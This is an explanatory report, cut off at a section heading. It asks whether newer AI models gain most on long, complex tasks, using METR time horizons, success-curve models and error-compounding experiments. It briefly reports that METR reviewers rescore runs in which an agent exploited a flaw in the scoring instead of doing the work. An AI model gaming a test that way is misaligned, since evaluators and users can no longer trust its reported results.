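# Do AI capability gains grow with task length and complexity, and what would that mean for forecasts?

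## What does it mean for a model's advantage to grow with task length?

Researchers used to measure how far a new language model surpassed the old one mostly with short questions that the model answered in a single reply. Companies now also sell their models as agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, run commands, read files and browse the web, sometimes for hours. Tests of this kind of work are called agentic benchmarks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, added an agentic benchmark called AA-Briefcase to its index of model performance. The benchmark's tasks come from knowledge-work projects of several weeks, each with many linked parts and thousands of source files. In the same update, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because models had saturated it, scoring so close to the top that the test no longer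 separated them.

Since the arrival of AI agents, developers and forecasters have often said that newer models have their largest advantage over older ones on long, complex tasks. If they are right, comparisons on short tasks understate how fast AI is improving, and work that takes people days or weeks may be closer to automation than one would expect from ordinary test scores. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a long task and how the advantage is measured, and on one natural reading the claim follows from little more than arithmetic.

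### What developers claim at launch

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the plainest recent version of this claim when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the announcement, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company wrote that "the longer and more complex the task, the larger Fable 5's lead" over its other models. On its product page, *Claude Fable*, Anthropic invites customers to bring "days-long, complex, and asynchronous tasks previous models couldn't sustain".

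The launch scores quoted in press reports can't be used to test Anthropic's claim. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* relayed Anthropic's scores for whole benchmarks, such as 80.3% for Fable 5 on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. None of these scores separates short tasks from long ones, and they compare Fable 5 with competitors, whereas Anthropic's claim was about its own earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent* does compare it with an earlier Anthropic model, giving a gain of 5.7% over Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, which at that time combined ten evaluations. A small gain on a combined index could equally come from a large gain on the longest tasks and almost none elsewhere, or from a small, even gain on everything.

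Anthropic launched a successor in November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with a list of achievements: software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are impressive, but one cannot calculate a lead from them without knowing how often the older model succeeds at the same work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz wrote that the new model would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that it was suited to difficult, very complex or long tasks. This is a useful impression from a reviewer, but he did not measure the difference.

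Other developers have made weaker or different claims. According to Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast*, Google described Gemini 3.1 Pro as better at handling long, multi-step tasks. This is a weaker claim because the model may have improved just as much on short tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, stressed "how much more it can do with less guidance" and its ability to work out what an unclear problem requires, according to AFP's *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026). His claim is about handling vague tasks, which may take only ten minutes.

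OpenAI has since published the breakdown by task length that the launch claims call for, though in a research report rather than an advertisement for a model. *Research acceleration* (2026), the November edition of OpenAI's account of how coding agents have changed its own research, estimates that from March to October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains in percentage points were nearly equal, at 23 and 22, but the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and increased by a factor of 2.7 on the longer ones. Anyone who says that an advantage grows with task length therefore has to say whether they are measuring it in percentage points or as a ratio.

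### Length is human time, and complexity is something else

In nearly all of this literature, task length means the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. This convention comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for most of its tasks the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. These professionals have no prior familiarity with the task, and METR compares them with new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would usually finish a two-hour task in less than two hours.

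Task length is easily confused with how long the AI runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 30 hours Anthropic reports for Fermat's Last Theorem refers to running time, as does the product page's statement that Fable 5 can work for days at a time. Running time alone doesn't show how long a task would take people, since a model that runs for two days may be doing something a person would finish in an afternoon or something that would take a team a year.

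The length of a task is different from the total amount of work. If a model is given a thousand separate mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of the model) could each take one problem without communicating. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few hidden facts can be split up in the same way, so it isn't one long task either. Adding more separate problems doesn't increase a newer model's lead as a share of the work. If an older model solves 80% of the problems and a newer one solves 90%, they will solve about 800 and about 900 out of a thousand, so the lead is still 10 percentage points.

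METR's standard example of a task that really is long is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Adding people does not help much, because each hour of work depends on the hours before it.

Task complexity covers whatever makes a task hard apart from its length, including steps that depend on one another, unclear goals, missing feedback, and other people whose cooperation or opposition matters. Long tasks tend to have more of all this, but length and complexity don't always go together. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a METR task that took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. The programmer has to write functions that process payments and avoid duplicates when transactions arrive out of step from different time zones and in different currencies. The task has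 many edge cases and interacting rules, but its 3,000-word specification leaves no doubt about what counts as success. By contrast, a scientist choosing between two research directions may need only an afternoon to decide, but it may be years before anyone knows whether she chose well.

METR's tasks vary widely in length but much less in complexity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task automatically, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None requires the model to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can infer almost nothing from the results about the automation of knowledge work. That seems too strong, since writing correct software is a large part of some people's jobs. But finding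 that a model's lead grows from one-minute to ten-hour tasks like these doesn't show whether it would also grow on vague or contested tasks.

METR has begun to fill the gap with its newest evaluations, from November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some capabilities, including coding, kept improving exponentially. Anthropic's phrase "longer and more complex"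 therefore combines a claim about length with a claim about complexity, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

### Success curves and time horizons

If one gives a model many tasks of different lengths and records how often it succeeds, one can plot its probability of success against task length. The result is the model's success curve, and it slopes downwards. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a summary of its original study of March 2025, reported that the models of that time succeeded almost always on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours. To draw the curve, METR fits a logistic function, which has the shape of a stretched S. With time on a logarithmic scale one can write it as

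p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success and T the task length. The number h is the length at which p is exactly one half, since T/h is then 1. The number b is the slope: the larger it is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve reaches a chosen success rate. The most common choice is 50%, which makes the horizon equal to h. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the technical paper behind the summary, defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

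Marcus considers human time a flawed measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. In 2025 he pointed to tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as circling each letter r in "strawberry", as a test for anyone who expected models to manage an hour's work. But METR found that human time strongly predicts whether models succeed. A success curve needs only that relationship, which still allows many exceptions. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR notes that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each two-hour task. Tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, and complexity is one obvious candidate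 for the difference.

Forecasters state the claim in terms of a model's 50% horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR found in 2025 that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months for six years. It projected from this trend that in under five years agents would independently complete a large share of the software tasks that then took people days or weeks. The forecast post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its estimates in early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow, but still treated the pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models manage only far shorter tasks in the actual work of AI companies.

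The forecasters are making a claim about how fast a single number, h, rises, whereas the developers are comparing two whole curves. The rise in h does not prove that newer models gain most on the longest tasks, as a worked example shows.

### Four ways to measure one improvement

The table compares the success rates of two hypothetical models at four task lengths. Both models have a slope b of 1, but the older has a 50% horizon of 1 hour and the newer has a 50% horizon of 4 hours. Given these values, the formula determines each model's success rate at every length.

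| Task length | Older model | Newer model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | Cut in failures | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% | 14 | 1.2 | 71% | 4 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 | 60% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 | 38% | 4 |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 14 | 3.4 | 15% | 4 |

Measured in percentage points, the newer model's advantage grows with task length and then shrinks. It peaks at 33 points on two-hour tasks, midway between the two models' horizons on a logarithmic scale. On very short tasks the older model already succeeds so often that there is little left to gain, and on very long ones both models mostly fail. A benchmark that models have saturated falls at the short end of this range, where the gain is small, which is one reason why scores on short questions can make a new model look like a minor revision.

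The ratio of the newer model's success rate to the older one's rises steadily with task length, from 1.2 on 15-minute tasks to 3.4 on 16-hour tasks, and would approach 4 on extremely long tasks. But the share of the older model's failures that the newer one eliminates falls from 71% to 15% over the same range. Whether the newer model's advantage grows or shrinks with task length therefore depends on which measure is used.

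The last column uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under the formula, the odds are (h/T)^b, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is b × (ln h − ln T). If both models have the same b, the terms in T cancel when the older model's log-odds are subtracted from the newer one's. The difference is b × ln(4/1), or about 1.39, so by this measure the newer model improved equally on tasks of every length.

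The best measure depends on what it will be used for. A manager who assigns a hundred tasks and wants to know how many more will be finished should look at the difference in percentage points. The ratio of success rates is more useful to someone who can check answers easily and needs only one good one, such as a mathematician looking for a proof, because it determines how many attempts a success takes. Someone who must find and repair bad work will care about the reduction in failures. Log-odds have no comparable practical use, but they remove the compression at the top and bottom of the percentage scale, which makes changes in the shape of the curve visible.

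Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure, including log-odds, shows the true size of an improvement. To say how much better one model is than another, we would need a scale on which each extra unit always stands for the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of heat, and AI has no such scale. Benchmarks can rank models but can't establish how far apart they are. Lewis also observes that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative and a higher success rate only a bonus. If he is right, whether a model's lead grows with task length depends on the measure used. We can still ask whether it grows by a stated measure, which is enough for many purposes.

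Whether Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 grows on harder tests depends on how the lead is measured. At launch, Fable 5 scored 80.3% to GPT-5.5's 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, and 29.3% to 5.7% on FrontierCode Diamond, a much harder software test, according to Republic World. The lead is nearly the same in percentage points, at 22 and 24. Fable 5's success rate was 1.4 times GPT-5.5's on the easier test and 5.1 times on the harder one, but it failed 52% less often on the easier test and only 25% less often on the harder one. Its odds of success were 2.9 times GPT-5.5's on SWE-Bench Pro and 6.9 times on FrontierCode Diamond, so the lead does grow by the log-odds measure. But that is growth with difficulty, and low scores don't show that a test's tasks are long. The two benchmarks may also differ in many other ways, so the scores are consistent with Anthropic's statement but also with other explanations.

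### Parallel shift and flattening

The claim that a newer model's advantage grows with task length thus has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, the newer model's success curve has the same slope as the older model's but lies further to the right. The invented models above are an example of this parallel shift. The gain in log-odds is the same at every length, but the ratio of success rates still rises with length, as it must for any two curves of this shape with a common slope. A developer who uses that ratio to say that a new model's lead is largest on the longest tasks may therefore be reporting only general improvement.

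In the strong form, the newer model's curve also falls less steeply. With this flattening, b is smaller for the newer model, so the gain in log-odds grows as tasks get longer. Something about long tasks in particular would then have become easier for the model, beyond its general improvement.

A rising time horizon does not distinguish the two. The older model, with a horizon of 1 hour and a slope of 1, could have three different successors, each with a horizon of 4 hours.

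| Task length | Older model (b = 1) | Steeper successor (b = 2) | Parallel successor (b = 1) | Flatter successor (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 99.6% | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 6% | 20% | 33% |

A chart of 50% horizons would show the three successors at the same point, with four times the older model's horizon. But the steeper successor is no better than the older model on 16-hour tasks, and its largest gain in log-odds is on the shortest tasks. The flatter successor is no better than the older model on 15-minute tasks, but its odds of success are twice as high at 1 hour, four times as high at 4 hours and eight times as high at 16 hours. Only the flatter successor satisfies the strong claim. For a given horizon, a flatter curve means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less reliability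 on shorter ones, so an employer with many one-hour jobs would do better with the steeper successor.

A second horizon would distinguish the three successors. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes for the older model, 2 hours for the steeper successor, 1 hour for the parallel one, and still 15 minutes for the flatter one. The slope b equals ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. If both horizons grow at the same rate, that ratio stays fixed and so does the slope. If the curves are flattening, the 50% horizon must grow faster than the 80% horizon. METR describes the trends in its two horizons as very similar, which is what a series of parallel shifts would produce.

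The most direct evidence comes from comparing both models' success rates, converted into log-odds, at several task lengths. Even this comparison can mislead, because a few faulty tasks can produce what looks like flattening. Suppose that one task in twenty at every length is broken and impossible to pass, and that the newer model's true improvement is a parallel shift from 1 hour to 4. On 15-minute tasks, the measured success rates are then 76% and 89%, so the odds appear to multiply by only 2.7. On 16-hour tasks, the broken tasks hardly matter because both models fail most of the time anyway, and the measured odds multiply by almost 4. An analyst who did not know about the broken tasks would see a gain that grows with task length, even though those tasks alone caused the smaller measured gain on short tasks.

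## Why might small improvements matter more on long tasks?

The usual explanation is that errors compound. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its step accuracy. Suppose also that an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more likely, and that the model can't repair its errors. It then completes the task only if it gets all n steps right, which happens with probability p^n. Its 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n at which p^n = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

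At a step accuracy of 99%, the horizon (the task length at which success is 50% likely) is about 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is about 138. This half-point improvement would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it makes success on a 500-step task about twelve times as likely.

| Steps | Success at 99% step accuracy | Success at 99.5% | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | Odds multiply by |
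|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 | 12 | 13 |

The horizon doubles because the error rate halves, from 1% to 0.5%. When step accuracy p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. Each further doubling takes a smaller rise in accuracy, first to 99.75% and then to about 99.88%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and concludes that slowing progress on short tests is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons.

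The AI researcher Yann LeCun had earlier used the same assumptions to argue the opposite, in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He reasoned that any step accuracy below 100% brings success close to zero on a long enough task. Both conclusions are consistent with the formula, which shows how much reducing errors helps but not how hard it is to reduce them. Raising step accuracy from 99.5% to 99.75% may take as much research as raising it from 99% to 99.5%, or much more.

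### Carrying out a plan

To test whether models fail long tasks in this way, Sinha and colleagues designed one that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the total.

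The main experiments used seven open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers told them to answer without first reasoning in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that did almost as well on the first step, as expected if small differences in step accuracy compound. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because every model was given the dictionary.

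Reasoning in writing made an even larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are many times larger than the models in the main experiments, couldn't add up more than six numbers in a single turn without it. When models reasoned in writing, GPT-5 could handle a list of 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the compounding formula, these lengths imply a step accuracy of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a gap of about 0.04 percentage points corresponds to a fivefold difference in length. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do far better.

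### Errors that lead to more errors

The experiments also contradicted the formula's assumption that step accuracy stays constant, since it fell over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, but this loss shrank as models got larger and almost vanished above 200 billion parameters. Errors in the record lowered accuracy further, and this additional loss did not shrink with model size.

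Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when it can see its earlier ones. They suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is more errors. Telling models to check their previous answers did not reliably help. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

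Self-conditioning matters on tasks that tolerate some errors or leave time to repair them. It can't explain why models fail the running-total task, where the first error already counts as failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that on more realistic software and computer-use tasks, an agent's step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Difficult stretches of a task would also produce consecutive errors, so this figure alone doesn't show that one error causes the next, but the experiment with rewritten answers shows that it can.

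Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested what goes wrong in a long chain of steps by having Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without written reasoning. The model had to number each record, add two integers and flag any record it had seen before. Over 20 runs it numbered all 8,000 records correctly, but its per-step risk of a first error in spotting duplicates was about six times as high after step 200 as before. When Serval changed one of the model's own answers so that the count was 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

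Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic hash through a chain of 196 tool calls, in which a single wrong number spoils the result. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, of which 21 were correct, and another 71 runs produced no answer. The success rate collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was missing from its context. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning, perhaps because the last answer contained everything they needed. Step accuracy therefore depends partly on what the surrounding software keeps in the model's context. Neither experiment used a leading model of 2026, so it is unclear how much these results apply to the best current agents.

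### Ord's half-life

The compounding formula counts steps, whereas METR measures task length in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected the two by proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute is one that a human would need. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, as the number of atoms does in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

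success rate = (1/2)^(T/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for T/h gives ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, which is the 80% horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore about 3.1 times the 80% horizon for any agent, and halving the hazard rate doubles both. This would explain why METR's original study found almost the same doubling time for each, 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80%.

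When the hazard rate falls, the success curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic time axis and moves to the right. In that sense, Ord's account predicts a parallel shift. But this shift raises the log-odds of success equally at every task length only if the curves are logistic. Exponential curves drop faster at long lengths, so the gain in log-odds grows with task length, as the last column of the table above shows. An analyst who compared log-odds at several lengths might therefore report that the curve had flattened, even though the hazard rate had fallen by the same factor for every minute of work.

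Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six models. By his account, they fit about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, which have an extra parameter, but he did not run a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough to the 3.1 implied by an exponential curve, given the noise in the data. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* puts the ratio for models generally at roughly 5. The exponential curve fits human results worse. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours if the hazard is constant, but their actual rate was above 20%.

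Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change:

success rate = (1/2)^((T/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon. Newer models had lower hazards than older ones at every length, but k changed little, so in the revised account too, the curve moves without changing shape.

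A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that agents get more reliable as they work. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. If so, the average hazard over all tasks falls even when the hazard is constant within each task, because the successes at long lengths come mostly from the easier tasks.

### Hilton's hardest part

Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers another reason why long tasks are difficult: the more parts a task has, the likelier it is that one of them is very hard. In his simplified version, the hardest part alone decides whether a model succeeds. Draw one random number for each part of the task, to stand for its difficulty, and a fixed quantity of random numbers for the model, which is larger for more capable models. The model succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Since every number is equally likely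 to be the highest, a model with m numbers succeeds on a task of n parts with probability

m / (m + n) = 1 / (1 + n/m)

If the number of parts is proportional to task length, Hilton's account gives METR's logistic curve with a slope b of exactly 1. Every model then has the same slope, so a better model gains equally in log-odds at every length, which is a parallel shift in the strict sense. The account also predicts that a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon.

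Hilton compared this prediction with the slopes fitted by METR's code, which ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 AI models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were a little below 1. He attributes this to noise, because human time is an imprecise measure of how many parts a task has, and the imprecision flattens the fitted curve. The slopes didn't fall steadily from older models to newer ones, as they would if the curves had been flattening. They also didn't clearly shift when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's o1 had a slope of 0.74 and its preview version 0.88, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o. But these models all date from early 2025 or before.

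In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of around two hours and always failed on others, which supports Hilton on one point. If GPT-5 failed only because of random slips at a constant rate, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. Some of these tasks must contain something GPT-5 couldn't do, or at least be much harder per minute than the others. The running-total task counts against Hilton, because its steps are all about equally easy and models still fail more often on longer sequences.

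Hilton calls both accounts imperfect, because his ignores failures on the easier parts of a task and Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. In a reply to Hilton, Ord suggested treating a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the model must pass. Ord's constant hazard would be the special case in which the challenges are equally difficult, and Hilton's account would be the case in which success depends only on the hardest one. This approach seems more realistic, but fitting it would take better data than METR had.

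### When agents repair their mistakes

People who do a long job fix many of their mistakes along the way. If a model with step accuracy p repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, its chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and its 50% horizon is about 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r)) steps. At 99% step accuracy, the horizon is 69 steps for a model that repairs none of its errors, 138 for one that repairs half, and about 690 for one that repairs 90%. Developers could therefore extend horizons tenfold by improving error repair alone.

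Agents repair some of their errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that in 39 to 44% of successful runs on 36 command-line tasks, the agent hit an error and fixed it. That figure excludes failed runs. Rahman and colleagues included them in a study of 2,518 runs, and found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, they never noticed the mistake. The study counted only decisions that led away from a solution as mistakes, so agents presumably recover more often from minor slips.

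The newest models are not much better at recovery when researchers test it directly. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark with three environments, no model fully recovered without help in more than 21% of runs in any environment. Even with a repair plan, the best result was 34%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. The benchmark includes errors that have no known fix, so these rates understate how often models recover from fixable ones. Fixing the original error often wasn't enough for a full recovery. In one environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when given a plan but never fully recovered.

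Recovery depends heavily on feedback. Software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because rich feedback from the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. Agents can also ignore feedback. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence.

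A system can catch errors by voting when the steps are simple enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps by sampling several answers for each move and choosing between them by vote. A single model with 99.99% accuracy per step and no way to repair errors would have practically no chance of completing a million steps. But voting requires a task that divides into small steps, and it helps only if the right answer is the most common one. A research project or a negotiation rarely meets either condition.

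Better error repair flattens the curve only if the share of errors repaired rises more on longer tasks, perhaps because they offer more tests to run and more time to notice that something is wrong. If the share rises by a similar amount on tasks of every length, the curve shifts as it would with better step accuracy. A newer model would also gain most on long tasks if its errors no longer made later ones more likely, since an early error in a long task has more later steps to affect.

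Recovery from errors may also help less as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, which they are worse at correcting without outside help. In that case r would fall as p rises, and the horizon would grow more slowly than the compounding formula predicts.

### Telling the explanations apart

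The accounts largely agree near the 50% horizon and differ far from it. The table gives the success rates each account implies for an older model with a 50% horizon of 1 hour and a newer one with a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The figure in brackets is the factor by which the odds of success multiply from the older model to the newer one.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Hardest part |
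|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% to 96% (4.3) | 74% to 88% (2.5) | 80% to 94% (4) |
| 1 hour | 50% to 84% (5.3) | 50% to 74% (2.8) | 50% to 80% (4) |
| 4 hours | 6% to 50% (15) | 20% to 50% (3.9) | 20% to 50% (4) |
| 16 hours | 0.0015% to 6% (4,400) | 2.6% to 20% (9.7) | 6% to 20% (4) |

A constant hazard implies that the older model almost never succeeds on tasks sixteen times as long as its horizon, while the hardest-part account implies a 6% success rate. A few hundred attempts at such tasks would distinguish the two accounts. The falling hazard is harder to distinguish from the hardest part, and the difference matters most for very reliable work. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the length that METR's type of curve gives. To find out which curve is right, researchers would need thousands of attempts at tasks that models almost always complete.

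METR's existing data can't settle the matter. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compares how well several curves predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve and the usual logistic curve did about equally well. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, which favours a parallel shift over flattening. But with only about 230 tasks, fitting a separate slope for each model may add more noise than information, even if the true slopes differ.

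Controlled experiments could better distinguish failures caused by random slips from failures caused by the hardest part of a task. Adding equally easy steps should reduce success in the first case but make little difference in the second. The timing of fatal errors could also help distinguish them. If the risk of a fatal error were constant throughout a run, these errors would be spread fairly evenly over failed runs, unless the agent almost always fails. Wang and colleagues found that they came early, at a median of 18% of the way through. But failed runs can continue long after the error, which makes it fall earlier as a share of the run. One agent they describe sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

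Researchers could test whether better error recovery slows the decline in success rates as tasks get longer. They could insert the same error into runs of an older and a newer model, on tasks of several lengths, and count how often each model still succeeded. If the newer model's advantage in repairing errors grew with task length, this would support the strong form of the developers' claim.

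## What do METR's tests show about gains at different task lengths?

Since March 2025, METR has published results that help test whether newer models gain most on long tasks. By mid-2026 the results covered 26 models and 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. They leave little doubt that models can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. But they don't convincingly show that success curves have become flatter, which would have to be true for the strong form of the developers' claim to hold.

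### From tasks to a time horizon

METR combined three benchmarks because no single one was both easy enough for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and hard enough for the models of 2025, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make progress given eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplies the remaining tasks.

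METR typically bases a task's human time on about four attempts by professionals, who get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It uses the geometric mean, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

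To test a model, METR connects it to software that gives it tools and lets it act step by step. METR tunes this agent on a small, separate group of tasks, then has it attempt each main task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Reviewers look for runs where the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. METR then counts each run as a success or a failure.

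METR then fits its logistic curve to each model's results. The curve is a straight line on a plot of the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length. If the slope b is 1, each doubling of length halves the odds. A model with odds of 64 to 1 on one-minute tasks therefore reaches even odds after six doublings, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 16 minutes.

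Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that no family dominates the fit. To get a confidence interval, it resamples the families, tasks and runs many times and re-estimates the horizon each time.

Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to fit each model's curve, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is an observed result rather than an assumption of the method. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the data from 2019 to March 2025, but exponential growth fitted much better than either.

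### How fast the horizon has grown

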